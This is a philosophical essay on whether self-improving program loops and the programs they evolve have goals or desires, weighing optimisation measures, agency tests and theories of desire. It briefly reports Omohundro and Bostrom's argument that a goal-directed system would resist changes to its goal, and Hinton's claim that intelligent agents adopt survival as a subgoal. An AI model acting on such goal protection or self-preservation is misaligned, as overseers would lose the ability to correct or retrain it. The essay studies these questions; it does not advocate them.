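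Critics object that this standard is too broad, since we could describe anything as having beliefs and goals. Dennett considered describing a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. From this description, we can correctly predict that the lectern won't move. Dennett replied that we could already predict this without the description, so it gives us no reason to treat the lectern as having beliefs.

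Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this reply more exact in a 2008 post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. He argues that a description of a mind's goals and power is worth having only if it shortens our description of what happens by more than its own length, and only if there is no better description that doesn't mention goals. We don't need to say that a coin wants to land heads if we can say that it always lands heads. He expects talk of optimisation to help most when we can't predict a system's steps but can still predict where it will end up.

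By this standard, we don't need the intentional stance for the ball, because its steps are as easy to predict as its final position. We hardly need it for a thermostat either, since the rule "on when cold, off when warm" covers everything it does. The loop is a better candidate because we can predict that its scores will rise if enough random edits help, even though nobody could predict which edit will help next.

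However, a mechanical description also supports that prediction. The loop copies high-scoring programs more often, and some edits raise the score. This description is about as short as "the loop wants high scores" and more informative, because it mentions the edits, and whether scores rise depends on them. Harris similarly found that he could leave intentions out of his model of self-designing programs. The intentional stance may be more useful for a meta agent that plans its own changes, since no equally short mechanical summary of a language model is available.

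### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's post also proposes a way to measure how much a process has achieved. We need a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from best to worse. We then count how many are at least as good as the outcome the process produced:

optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

If there are 1,024 candidate programs and the loop finds the best one, its optimisation power is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Finding the second-best would count as 9 bits. Each extra bit means the target was half as large.

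But blind sampling can do just as well. Suppose we want a program from the best 1/1,024 of a very large set of candidates. If we draw 1,023 at random and keep the best, on average only 1/1,024 of the candidates will be better than it. The chance of drawing at least one program from the top 1/1,024 is about 63% with 1,024 draws and 99% with 4,700. Something still has to score the programs and remember the best one, but no program builds on any other, and apart from that comparison, nothing in the procedure looks like the pursuit of a goal.

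The number of bits measures what the process achieved. It doesn't show whether anything wanted that result or how efficiently the process reached it. In the AutoML-Zero experiments, about one random program in 10 million did well enough on the straight-line task, so finding one counts as about 23 bits. The improvement loop found such programs five times as often as random search did, but each success counts the same for both methods.

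One reader of Yudkowsky's post made this objection, pointing out that the formula leaves out the number of trials. In the forum discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, a participant replied that the formula already includes resources such as computing time and memory implicitly. That could be true if we ranked outcomes partly by the resources used to reach them, but ranking programs by test scores alone ignores those resources. Yudkowsky has also suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, which would favour the loop over blind sampling.

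The measure can give odd results for our other two systems. Suppose a room without heating is equally likely to be at any temperature between 0°C and 32°C. A thermostat that keeps the room within half a degree of 20°C confines it to one thirty-second of that range, so it scores 5 bits. If the ball comes to rest within the lowest 1/1,024 of the bowl's surface, it scores 10 bits and appears to be a more powerful optimiser than the thermostat.

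This happens because we compared the ball with one placed in the bowl at random. If we compare it with what balls normally do in bowls, reaching the bottom is expected and the score falls to nearly zero. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this choice explicit by requiring a default distribution, which describes what we would expect without the action we are measuring. We could compare the loop's result with random code, with the starting program, or with what a programmer would have written in an afternoon, and each comparison would give a different number of bits.

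We also need to know what sort of optimiser we are looking for. Another reader pointed out that if any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits of optimisation, an outcome of only 10 bits is evidence that there isn't one.

### Flint's optimising systems

*The ground of optimization*, a 2020 essay by Alex Flint, focuses on recovery from disturbances rather than on improbable outcomes. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way.

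Flint's example is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone interrupts the program and changes its current guess from 1.3 to 5, it carries on from 5 and, given enough time, gives the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference. Flint contrasts the program with billiard balls, which come to rest in different places if we move one of them, and with a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push.

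The loop qualifies for the same reason as the square-root program: if we delete or damage some of its sorting programs, it will still tend towards programs that pass the tests. The thermostat and the ball qualify too. Flint deliberately includes the ball but considers it a weak case, because it stops if we put a barrier in its path, whereas a robot with the job of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over.

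Flint doesn't claim that every optimising system has a goal in the fuller sense. He counts a tree, which regrows after someone cuts off a branch, as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. He also thinks it is a mistake to look for the part of the tree that does the optimising. *Order-theoretic optimization* makes the related point that an optimising system may contain no optimiser, and so no one to judge which states are better.

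This fits the improvement loop well. The random edits, the tests and the copying rule are all necessary, and none of them improves programs alone. But the definition is less clear for a loop whose score has no upper limit, because such a loop has no fixed set of final states to reach. Flint treats a similar case, a person trying to make money, as an optimising system with no fixed end point. The field also still has no agreed formal definition of an optimising system, according to *Defining optimization*.

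### Formal tests for agents

Other researchers have tried to define agents more narrowly. Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's two stances into competing hypotheses. A "device" is a system that we describe by listing what it does in response to each input, and an "agent" is one that we describe by the function it optimises. We then use Bayes' rule to find out how probable it is that we are looking at an agent, given behaviour b:

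P(agent | b) = P(b | agent) P(agent) / [P(b | agent) P(agent) + P(b | device) P(device)]

Suppose the agent hypothesis and its alternative start out equally likely, and we then see the best programs in a run keep improving. If this is four times as probable under the agent hypothesis, the probability of an agent rises from 50% to 80%. But suppose we add a third hypothesis, that the loop is a device that keeps whichever programs pass more tests. This device would behave exactly as the agent would, so the observations aren't evidence for one over the other, and their relative probability depends on how probable we thought each was to begin with.

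The paper therefore calls its definition "relative", and two observers could disagree about whether the same loop is goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) expresses a similar view in its title.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test that doesn't depend on which description is more convenient. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If we rewired an ordinary thermostat so that its "heat" signal turned on a cooler, it would keep sending the signal as the room got colder, so it fails the test. The ball fails too, because it would roll downhill whatever the effects.

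To test the loop, we could change what its edits do. Suppose it is selecting for speed, and we move it to a computer on which a certain instruction is slow instead of fast. Edits that add the instruction used to raise the score and now lower it. After some testing, the loop stops keeping those edits, so it seems to pass. Whether it does depends on what we call its policy. The kind of program it keeps has changed, but its rule for keeping programs is the same. A loop with evolving mutation sizes adapts a little more, because the size of its edits can also change when their effects do.

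*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on this test. It distinguishes functional agency from phenomenal agency, which involves experience, and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. So even if the loop passes the test, it may have nothing like a human desire.

The test gives a yes or no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, measures how well a goal predicts what a system does. We start with a utility function, such as the test score. For each level of performance the system could reach, we find the most random way of choosing that still achieves it. We then take the one that best predicts the system's real choices. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better this one predicts those choices than random guessing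 does.

Consider a loop that compares two programs at a time and keeps one. Guessing at random leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each choice. If the loop always keeps the program with the higher score, the score predicts every choice perfectly, so its goal-directedness is 1 bit per choice. If it keeps the better program 90% of the time, some uncertainty remains:

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

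A loop that always keeps the first program in the list is just as predictable as the perfect chooser. But if the better program is equally likely to come first or second, the score doesn't help predict the choice, and the loop's goal-directedness with respect to the score is zero. AutoML-Zero draws ten programs and copies the best, so its goal-directedness is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per choice, if there are no ties.

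Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, this one separates the loop from blind luck, because a high score reached by chance wouldn't make the choices predictable. A thermostat that decides once a minute whether to heat the room would score up to 1 bit per decision. The ball could score as high if we treated each moment as a choice between rolling up and rolling down. The ball makes no such choice, but we can't learn that from the calculation, because we have to decide what counts as a choice before we begin.

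### Replacing the fitness function

Suppose someone replaces the fitness function halfway through a run, so that it scores programs higher for being shorter instead of counting passed tests. The loop immediately starts to favour short programs and may soon discard every program that can sort. It does nothing to restore the old function. A thermostat also does nothing to restore its old setting when someone turns the dial from 20°C to 15°C. The ball has nothing like a dial, so we would have to tilt or reshape the bowl to send it somewhere else.

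Whether the loop ever had the goal of passing tests depends on which account of goal-directedness we use, as the table shows.

| Account | Is the loop's response evidence against a goal? |
|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | No. The goal is whatever the feedback is correcting towards now |
| Nagel | Only if we count the replacement as a disturbance to overcome |
| Dennett | No. We now predict the loop's behaviour from a different goal |
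| Yudkowsky | No. We measure each half of the run against its own ranking |
| Flint | No. It makes the loop more like an agent |
| Orseau and colleagues | Yes, if a single function has to explain the whole run |
| Kenton and colleagues | No. Their test changes the effects of actions, not the goal |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Yes, if we use a single utility function for the whole run |
| Omohundro and Bostrom | Yes, if the system could foresee the change and prevent it |

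Flint calls this property retargetability. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place, and the robot will overcome obstacles on the way just as well. No comparable change would redirect a ball in a valley. He suggests that retargetability may be a sign of something similar to an agent. On his account, the loop is more like the robot than the ball because we can easily redirect it.

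For Nagel, the answer depends on whether the loop is still the same system. In Tugby's reconstruction, a system's goal is part of what makes it that system. The loop that selects short programs would then be a new system, and its behaviour would not be evidence of how persistent the old one was. If it is instead the same loop, it has failed to overcome an internal disturbance. It would then be less persistent, but it could still recover if its best programs were deleted.

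For Orseau and colleagues and for MacDermott and colleagues, the result depends on whether we analyse the two halves of the run together or separately. Suppose the fitness function is reversed halfway through. The loop then keeps the program that the old function scores higher in every comparison before the change and in none after it. Over the whole run, the old function predicts the loop's choices no better than chance. If we analyse the halves separately, each shows a full bit of goal-directedness per choice.

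Omohundro and Bostrom give the strongest reason to expect a goal-directed system to resist changes to its goal. A system that cares about passing tests, and understands that someone is about to change its fitness function, can predict that fewer programs will pass after the change, so it has a reason to protect the function. But the improvement loop has no model of the person making the change or of its own future, so it wouldn't resist even if it had a goal. A torpedo, a standard example of a goal-directed machine, wouldn't resist a change of target either.

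## What would it take for the loop to have a desire?

A system can tend towards a result without wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a woman who is disposed to stutter but doesn't desire to. Similarly, a nervous tennis player may serve in exactly the way he believes will cause a double fault, even though he badly wants to avoid one. So even if an improvement loop is goal-directed, it may have no desires.

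Whether the loop that evolves sorting programs has a desire depends on what a desire is and where we look for one. A desire could belong to the whole loop, the fitness function, or the stored scores.

### Beliefs and desires

The most widely accepted model of action explains what people do by pairing a desire with a belief. A woman goes to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes the kettle is there. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* compares beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map makes a destination easier to reach but can't supply one. Pettit (1998) points out in *Desire* that this model defines a desire by its role alongside belief, not by any particular feeling. The model therefore doesn't rule out machines with desires.

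Philosophers also say that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. If I believe it is raining and it isn't, my belief needs to change. If I want the room to be warm and it is cold, the room needs to change.

The stored scores resemble beliefs because they can be wrong, as when a memory error records a score of eight for a program that passed only six tests. The fitness function looks more like a desire, because the programs come to match it better over time, but this happens only because the copying rule favors high-scoring programs. If the rule copied the lowest-scoring programs instead, the programs would get worse under the same fitness function. The function alone is not a desire for programs to pass tests, since it only measures them. If anything in the loop does the job of a desire, it is the fitness function and the copying rule together.

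Philosophers also disagree about what direction of fit means. On one reading, a desire tends to make the world match it, and the loop tends to make its programs match its formula. On another, the world ought to match the desire, but it's hard to see why the world ought to match a formula.

### Theories of desire

People who want something usually try to get it, enjoy getting it, think well of it and keep thinking about it. Theories of desire differ over which of these is essential. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) describes three main theories that fit a scientific picture of the mind: one based on action, one on pleasure and one on learning. Other philosophers base desire on what seems good.

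| Theory | A system desires an outcome if it |
|---|---|
| Action | is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring the outcome about |
| Pleasure | is disposed to feel pleasure when the outcome seems real and displeasure when it doesn't |
| Goodness | sees the outcome as good |
| Learning | uses representations of the outcome to drive reward-based learning |

The action theory of desire is the most popular. In its simplest version, to desire an outcome is just to be disposed to bring it about. The loop meets that condition, but so does a woman with a stutter, who is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Many philosophers therefore also require a belief that the action will likely bring about the outcome.

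With that addition, a simple loop does not seem to have a desire. In an earlier example, random edits did more harm than selection could make up for. Something that wanted a higher average score and believed the edits were lowering it would make fewer of them. The loop would keep making them at the same rate, because it is disposed to follow a procedure that often raises scores, not to do whatever it believes will raise them.

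*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* uses the same definition but attributes desires more readily. It follows Dennett's intentional stance and grants a thermostat the very narrow desire to turn on the air conditioning when its thermometer gives a certain reading. This desire is not about the temperature of the room, since the thermostat will also turn on the air conditioning if sunlight falls on the thermometer in a cool room.

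The paper treats AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, in the same way. On this view, AlphaZero wants to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, but it doesn't want to win chess matches, because then it would try to persuade people to play. By this reasoning, the loop wants at most to copy whichever programs have higher scores. If it wanted good sorting programs, it would have a reason to look for the typing error that makes one of its ten tests impossible to pass.

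The pleasure theory is the least favourable to the loop. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that desire requires consciousness, and that we can imagine creatures that could never act but would still have desires because some things would please them. The loop, by contrast, acts on its programs but gives no sign of feeling anything. A high score, like Turing's reward signal, has its effect without any feeling. But the theory is controversial. Some philosophers think pleasure is what we feel when a desire is satisfied, in which case the desire must be something else.

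According to the goodness theory, to want something is to believe that it is good or, in a version that Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie developed separately, for it to appear good to you. Nothing in the loop represents a program as good, even when the program scores 8, because the loop would treat an 8 the same way if the score counted failed tests. But the theory has difficulty explaining animals' desires. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, yet they probably don't represent anything as good. If rats can have desires anyway, the lack of such a representation in the loop doesn't prove that it has no desires.

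Schroeder's own theory is the most favourable to the loop. He argues that the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine, is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and thoughts we associate with desire. He thinks this system drives a form of unconscious learning, and that desires are this kind of learning mechanism. Desires usually lead to action and pleasure, but they don't have to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this theory, an organism could desire sunny days without enjoying them or doing anything to bring them about, which many people find hard to accept.

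In the loop, a stored score represents how many tests a program passed and determines which programs spread. If this is reward-based learning, the loop desires that programs pass tests. The fitness function alone doesn't have this desire, because it never changes, and the stored scores are only the representations that drive the learning. Bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic have nothing like a stored score, so under the theory, the loop could have a desire even if the bacteria don't.

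The loop may not really learn, which weakens the case that it has a desire. When a rat learns to press a lever, the same rat behaves differently afterwards. In the loop, no program has to change, because copies of the better programs replace the worse ones. We could call the whole population the learner, but Schroeder's evidence comes from individual brains and doesn't show that populations can have desires.

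Holistic theories require a system to have enough of the usual features of desire, but they don't treat any one feature as essential. The loop has something like a disposition to act and perhaps something like learning, but it has no pleasure, no sense that anything is good, and no thoughts that keep returning to sorting. The threshold for having enough features is often vague, but a dog has far more of them than the loop does.

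### Functions that come from selection

These theories mostly concern what a system is like now, while others concern how it came to be that way. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped the ancestors of animals with hearts survive.

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that something has a function if it exists or persists because of its effects. Christopher Boorse showed that this was too broad with the example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, although poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Many philosophers of biology now require a history of selection for something to have a function. Ruth Millikan uses such histories to explain what mental states represent. In her version of the action theory, a desire is a state whose function is to produce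 certain actions. The tennis player's belief about double faults therefore isn't a desire to commit one, because causing double faults isn't its function.

Suppose an evolved sorting program contains a step that compares two neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The step spread because programs with it passed more tests. On this account, its function is to put numbers in order, even when a fault makes it do something else.

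The loop has no such history, because an engineer wrote it and no earlier process kept it because of its effects. Under the theory, parts of the selected program can therefore have functions even if the process that selected it has none. This distinction is less clear in hyperagents, where the meta agent that proposes changes is itself a product of earlier rounds. Recording past results may have spread among meta agents because it led to better descendants, in which case it would have a function.

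One objection is that something can have a function without a history of selection. *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that a newly invented gadget can have a clear function even though no evolutionary process selected it. A loop could likewise have a function because its engineer designed it to improve programs. Either way, having a function isn't enough for having a goal or a desire, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but doesn't want to pump it.

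### Dretske on learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain what it takes for behaviour to be an action that thought controls. Imagine a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When there is a red pellet in front of it, its visual system enters a certain state. At first this state has no special connection with pecking, but the pellets taste good, so the state comes to cause pecking. Dretske sets three conditions:

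1. An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

The bird then pecks because of what its internal state indicates. The loop satisfies the first condition, since a stored score of 8 correlates with a program that passes eight tests. But it doesn't satisfy the second. It never learned to copy high-scoring programs, because the engineer wrote the copying rule.

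An evolved program comes closer. It might set a marker whenever two numbers are out of order, and swap them whenever the marker is set. Selection kept this arrangement because the marker correlated with the order of the numbers. But Dretske requires learning, and he doesn't count evolution as learning. His example is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. It must have some internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change, but it didn't learn to respond to that state.

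Dennett asked why learning should matter so much, when evolution or design could produce the same arrangement. One answer is that plants and thermostats would count as agents if learning weren't required, but this helps only if we are already sure that they aren't agents.

### Does training give a system goals?

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that even Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network that labels pictures, satisfies them. During training, an internal pattern correlated with pictures of pandas comes to cause the label "panda". But AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything, because its answer to one picture has no effect on the next.

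Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. In a game, each move changes what the player sees next. A good player may have to make a move that earns no points now because it leads to points later. DQN learned to do this with a method called Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After every move, it adjusts its estimate according to the error

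R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the action just taken, R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a player has to open a door, which earns nothing, before taking a treasure worth 10 points. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity the program corrects each estimate by the full error. The first time the player takes the treasure, the error is 10, so the value of taking it rises to 10. The next time the player opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the value of opening it rises to 9. The program has learned to open the door because it leads to the treasure, even though opening it has never earned a point.

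In Butlin's view, a system is an agent, and has goals, only if it selects its outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning how they contribute to later success. Systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best are not generally agents, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation they face next. A program that plays an entire game by following its programmer's plan isn't an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything.

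The programs that the sorting loop keeps become the parents in the next round, so its choices affect what it can choose from later. But a simple loop keeps a program for its present score, regardless of how good its descendants will be. The loop therefore doesn't seem sensitive to instrumental value. One could reply that selection over many rounds favours lines with good descendants, as Harris showed, even if no single step takes them into account. Butlin doesn't test his account on biological populations, but he says it would count in the account's favour if most of them turned out not to be agents.

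Some loops are harder to exclude. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can favour a low-scoring agent because of its descendants, much as Q-learning favours opening the door because of what follows. If this counts as learning, the loop might have a goal by Butlin's standard.

The evolved programs can also differ in whether they have goals. A sorting program resembles AlexNet because the way it sorts one list doesn't affect which list comes next. Its parts may have functions, but the whole program has no goal. If a loop selects a game-playing program for its total score over a long game, that program is a better candidate for having a goal, because its early moves may have survived in the population by making later points possible. So a program could have a goal even if the loop that selected it had none.

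Butlin's account also applies to the language models that now write variants. He argues that training a model only to predict the next word in existing texts doesn't make it an agent, because its predictions have no effect on the texts it sees. To be an agent, a model needs training in which its outputs affect its later inputs, and a way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks with many steps could meet both conditions. A loop could then rely on an agent to write its variants without being an agent itself, which would make step 2 of the argument doubtful for that loop.

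Butlin accepts an odd consequence of this account. If engineers used supervised learning to train a second program to copy a game-playing agent's recorded moves, the two programs could behave identically, but only the first would be an agent. Likewise, an evolved program might have a goal, while identical code that a programmer happened to type would have none. This is reasonable if goals depend on history, but it means we can't find out whether a program has a goal by examining the program.

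Butlin also distinguishes his minimal sense of "goal" from the usual sense of having a goal in mind. DQN may have the goal of earning points without wanting them the way a human player does.

### Van Hateren's genuine goals

J. H. van Hateren, a researcher at the University of Groningen, thinks that selection alone never produces real goals but that a small addition to it can. In *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (2013), he starts with organisms that evolve by ordinary natural selection in a changing environment. They may seem to aim for high fitness, which he calls only an "as if" goal. In *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?* (2014), he compares it to saying that excited physical systems "tend to" fall to lower energies. The process just unfolds, and an observer sees a goal in it afterwards.

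He then lets each organism estimate its own fitness and adjust how much its offspring vary. Mutations are small when the estimate is high, since there is little reason to change, and large when it is low. Most large mutations are harmful, but a lineage heading for extinction has little to lose, and one lucky variant can multiply quickly. Biological cells similarly raise their mutation rates under stress, such as a lack of nutrients.

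In the model, the number of organisms of each type changes according to

τ dn/dt = Λ ∗ (f n) − n

Here n is the number of organisms of a type, f is their fitness (the average number of offspring per lifetime), and τ is the typical lifetime. Λ is a bell curve that spreads the offspring over similar types, an operation written as ∗. The curve's width is fixed in ordinary evolution, but in van Hateren's extended version it shrinks as the organism's estimate of its own fitness rises.

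The organisms can control only the typical size of a mutation, not its direction, but that control is enough to steer a population. Van Hateren shows this with an arbitrary rule. He arranges the types in a row and gives every fourth type small mutations and all the others large ones. The rule makes no type fitter, but the population still gathers at every fourth type because organisms leave these types more slowly than they leave the others.

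This rule would not last in nature because, unlike a rule based on estimated fitness, it doesn't help organisms reproduce. In 100 simulated contests, populations that used the fitness-based rule gradually drove populations with fixed mutation sizes to extinction. The simulations assumed that organisms estimate their fitness accurately, though van Hateren reports similar results when the estimates are somewhat wrong.

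He concludes that high estimated fitness is a genuine goal of these organisms and their lineage. The estimate is inside the organism, it predicts success instead of recording it, and it influences which variants appear. Selection also favors estimates that match true fitness.

### Loops that regulate their own search

An ordinary improvement loop has only an "as if" goal by this standard, because its mutations are the same size whether the programs are doing well or badly. Evolution strategies, in which each variant inherits its own mutation size, still have only an "as if" goal. Van Hateren discusses a close parallel in biology, where selection spreads genes that raise the mutation rate. He considers this passive, because selection sets the rate according to past results and the organism makes no prediction.

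Engineers could also program the loop to make larger edits whenever the best score has not risen for 20 rounds. The loop would then respond to its own lack of progress. But it would use scores it has already measured, and the rule would be part of the loop, whereas van Hateren's estimate is part of the organism and evolves with it.

To match his model more closely, each sorting program would need to predict how many copies it will leave. A program that predicted it would pass only three tests would change its offspring a lot, and one that predicted it would pass nine would change them very little. The offspring would also inherit the prediction method with small changes, so better methods could spread. This seems technically possible. A meta agent in the hyperagents system might even start making bigger changes when it predicted that its current approach would fail.

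Van Hateren (2015) would still hesitate to grant such programs goals of their own. *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* discusses experiments in which robots evolve to move quickly. The experimenter decides to let fast robots reproduce, so van Hateren regards the robots' goals as "parasitic on human goals". Living organisms can give up moving fast if something else helps them reproduce more. For a machine to do the same, it would have to gather its own materials and energy, reproduce without help, and keep evolving in new directions. He thinks there are compelling reasons not to build such a machine, because it could multiply like a plague and compete with people.

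He also considers giving machines an internal estimate of how well they serve some human purpose, such as moving quickly, instead of an estimate of fitness. He expects that if this estimate could evolve, it would gradually become an estimate of reproductive success, because that is what selection rewards. He expects this to happen faster in more intelligent machines. Engineers might prevent it by isolating the estimate from the parts that change, but he doubts that the machine would then have goals in his full sense.

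The simulations support the claim that adjusting variation can help a lineage survive. They don't establish that this turns an "as if" goal into a genuine one, which is a philosophical claim. A thermostat also has an internal state that influences what it does, and van Hateren has to explain why influencing random variation is so different. An engineer could write one line of code that sets a program's mutation size to 1 divided by its predicted score. It is hard to believe that adding this line would make the program want something. Van Hateren uses the term "goal", and a goal in his sense may fall well short of a desire.

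### McShea on wanting

The biologist Daniel McShea thinks wants depend on a physical structure. In *Machine wanting* (2013), he argues that wants are physical things or events, not ideas, so no chain of pure logic can end in one. In *Teleology*, an online essay with the same title as Tugby's book, he imagines a purely logical being that sees a bear charging at it. The being can work out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but can't deduce from this that it should care.

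McShea proposes that a goal-directed system consists of something small moving inside a larger field that guides it. A torpedo follows the field of sound around a ship, and a bacterium follows a gradient of food. He suggests that human wants work similarly. Someone who sets out to post a letter may stop to pick up a newspaper, answer the phone and take a detour, but she still ends up at the post office. McShea thinks her want is a large, slowly changing field in the brain that surrounds her thoughts and keeps directing them. He calls this speculation.

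*Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (2023) applies the theory to evolution. A lineage under natural selection counts as goal-directed to some degree, because its local ecology guides it as a food gradient guides a bacterium, though without anything like an animal's intentions. The fitness function could guide a population of programs in the same way. It applies to all of them, stays the same while they change, and brings them back towards higher scores after a setback. The field wouldn't have to be a physical object, since *Machine wanting* allows that one thing can be inside another virtually.

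But a field can guide something without being a desire. McShea describes sea turtles that use the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where they hatched. If anything wants to reach the beach, it is the turtle, not the field. The fitness function may likewise guide programs without wanting anything or giving them desires. McShea's point about logic doesn't settle the matter either, because a running computer is a physical system as well as a set of logical rules, and so is a brain.

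### Does wanting require something to lose?

The enactive approach in cognitive science connects wanting with staying alive. It builds on the work of the neuroscientist Francisco Varela. He and the biologist Humberto Maturana coined the term "autopoiesis" for a system that produces itself. A cell, for example, uses food to build the membrane and other parts that let it take in more food. If this process stops, the cell falls apart. So food is good for the cell and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks.

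In Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo says that to care about its survival, an AI would need a body whose parts depended on one another and on the outside world, with no guarantee that they would keep working. He imagines a robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise but can overheat when it practises too much. Such a robot might ask to postpone a task until the next day.

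The improvement loop has nothing at stake in this way. If its programs fail every test for a month, the computer keeps running the loop just as well. A low-scoring program may disappear, but it did nothing to keep itself going. A loop that had to earn money to pay for its own computing would be closer to Di Paolo's robot, because bad results could shut it down. It still wouldn't produce or repair its own parts.

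The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will adopt survival as an instrumental goal. On the enactive view, by contrast, concern for survival has to come first, because things can matter only to a system that has something to lose.

Van Hateren objects that treating self-maintenance as a goal in itself assumes that existing is better than not existing, a value judgment that doesn't apply to ordinary physical systems. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it, and few people think it has desires. Defenders of the enactive view can reply that a flame does far less than a cell to produce its own parts and regulate its surroundings. But people can also want things that have nothing to do with their survival or that threaten it, such as climbing a dangerous mountain. Wanting may have begun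 in organisms that had to keep themselves alive, but this doesn't show that every system with wants must maintain itself.

### Moral standing

The choice between these theories may have moral consequences. Many philosophers hold that a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it desires. If they and the simplest action theory are both right, stopping the sorting loop at eight tests out of ten would frustrate its desire and make it worse off. A broken heater would likewise make a thermostat worse off. An ordinary computer can run thousands of small loops, and a user could stop them all at once.

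Most people would take this as a reason to reject one of the two theories. We could keep the liberal theory of desire but say that unsatisfied desires matter only if the system is conscious, so the loop could have a desire without having any claim on us. Or we could adopt a stricter theory of desire. Under Strawson's theory, the loop would have no desires unless it could feel pleasure, and under the enactive view, it would have none unless it had to keep itself going.

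Views that base moral standing on agency raise similar questions. A program that learned to play Atari games is already an agent by Butlin's standard. He describes this as the most basic kind of agency, without plans, emotions or reflection, and doesn't claim that it brings any moral standing. Anyone who thinks agency is enough for moral standing has to either say how much of it is needed or accept that we have duties to game-playing programs.

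The same theory of desire also has to apply to both the loop and the programs it produces. Otherwise, someone might use a strict theory to show that the loop improves programs without wanting anything, and then a liberal one to show that the programs deserve moral concern. If a disposition to bring something about is enough for the programs to have a desire, it is enough for the loop too, and step 2 of the argument is false.

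## Whose goal is in the fitness function?

An engineer scores the sorting programs by the tests they pass because she wants a program that sorts. A critic can therefore say that the loop serves her desire, even if nothing in the loop has one. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compare this kind of selection to a horse breeder mating the fastest animals, and they say the fitness function reflects the researcher's goal. The horses don't need to want to be fast, but it would be odd to explain why they got faster without mentioning the breeder.

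### Borrowed and original purposes

Philosophers distinguish between purposes and meanings that a thing borrows and those it has originally. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because somebody wrote it as a reminder. The writer's own thought about milk seems different, since it doesn't need a reader to give it a meaning. John Searle argued that computers are like the shopping list, and a critic can say the same about a fitness function. On this view, without the engineer's purpose, a score of 8 would just be a number in memory, and a rise from 8 to 9 would not be an improvement.

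Daniel Dennett (1987) questioned this distinction in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* with the example of a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts the machine into a certain state, and it releases a drink. A Panamanian quarter-balboa has the same size and weight, so it also triggers this state, which counts as a mistake in the United States. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, accepting that coin becomes correct and accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake. The mechanism is the same in both countries, so the meaning of its state depends on what people use the machine for.

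Dennett claims that this is true of people as well as drinks machines. He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until then. To protect the capsule, this person builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, because nobody can predict what it will face over several centuries. If purposes are borrowed whenever they come from a designer's interests, all the robot's purposes are borrowed. But on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, our bodies and brains exist because they helped genes to survive, so by the same standard our purposes are borrowed from natural selection.

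One could object that only someone who has a purpose can give it to something else. The engineer had sorting in mind, but natural selection has no mind and so no purpose to give. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no mind, and concludes that a process with no purposes can produce them. If he is right, knowing where a purpose came from doesn't tell us whether something has it now. A woman who wants to be a doctor only because her parents hoped she would become one still wants to be a doctor.

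This reply supports the idea that the robot has purposes of its own more than it supports the same idea about the loop. The robot makes plans and changes them, which is some reason to think it has its own purposes, while the loop's stored formula is more like the coin mechanism. So Dennett answers one objection to saying that the loop has a purpose, but gives no reason to think that it does.

His argument matters more for the claim that improvement always depends on somebody's desire. Natural selection improved eyes and wings long before anyone wanted better ones. The engineer's desire explains why her loop exists and what it scores, but once the loop is running, it can continue without that desire. If she left the company and everyone forgot about the loop, the programs could still improve and pass more tests.

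### When the score and the purpose differ

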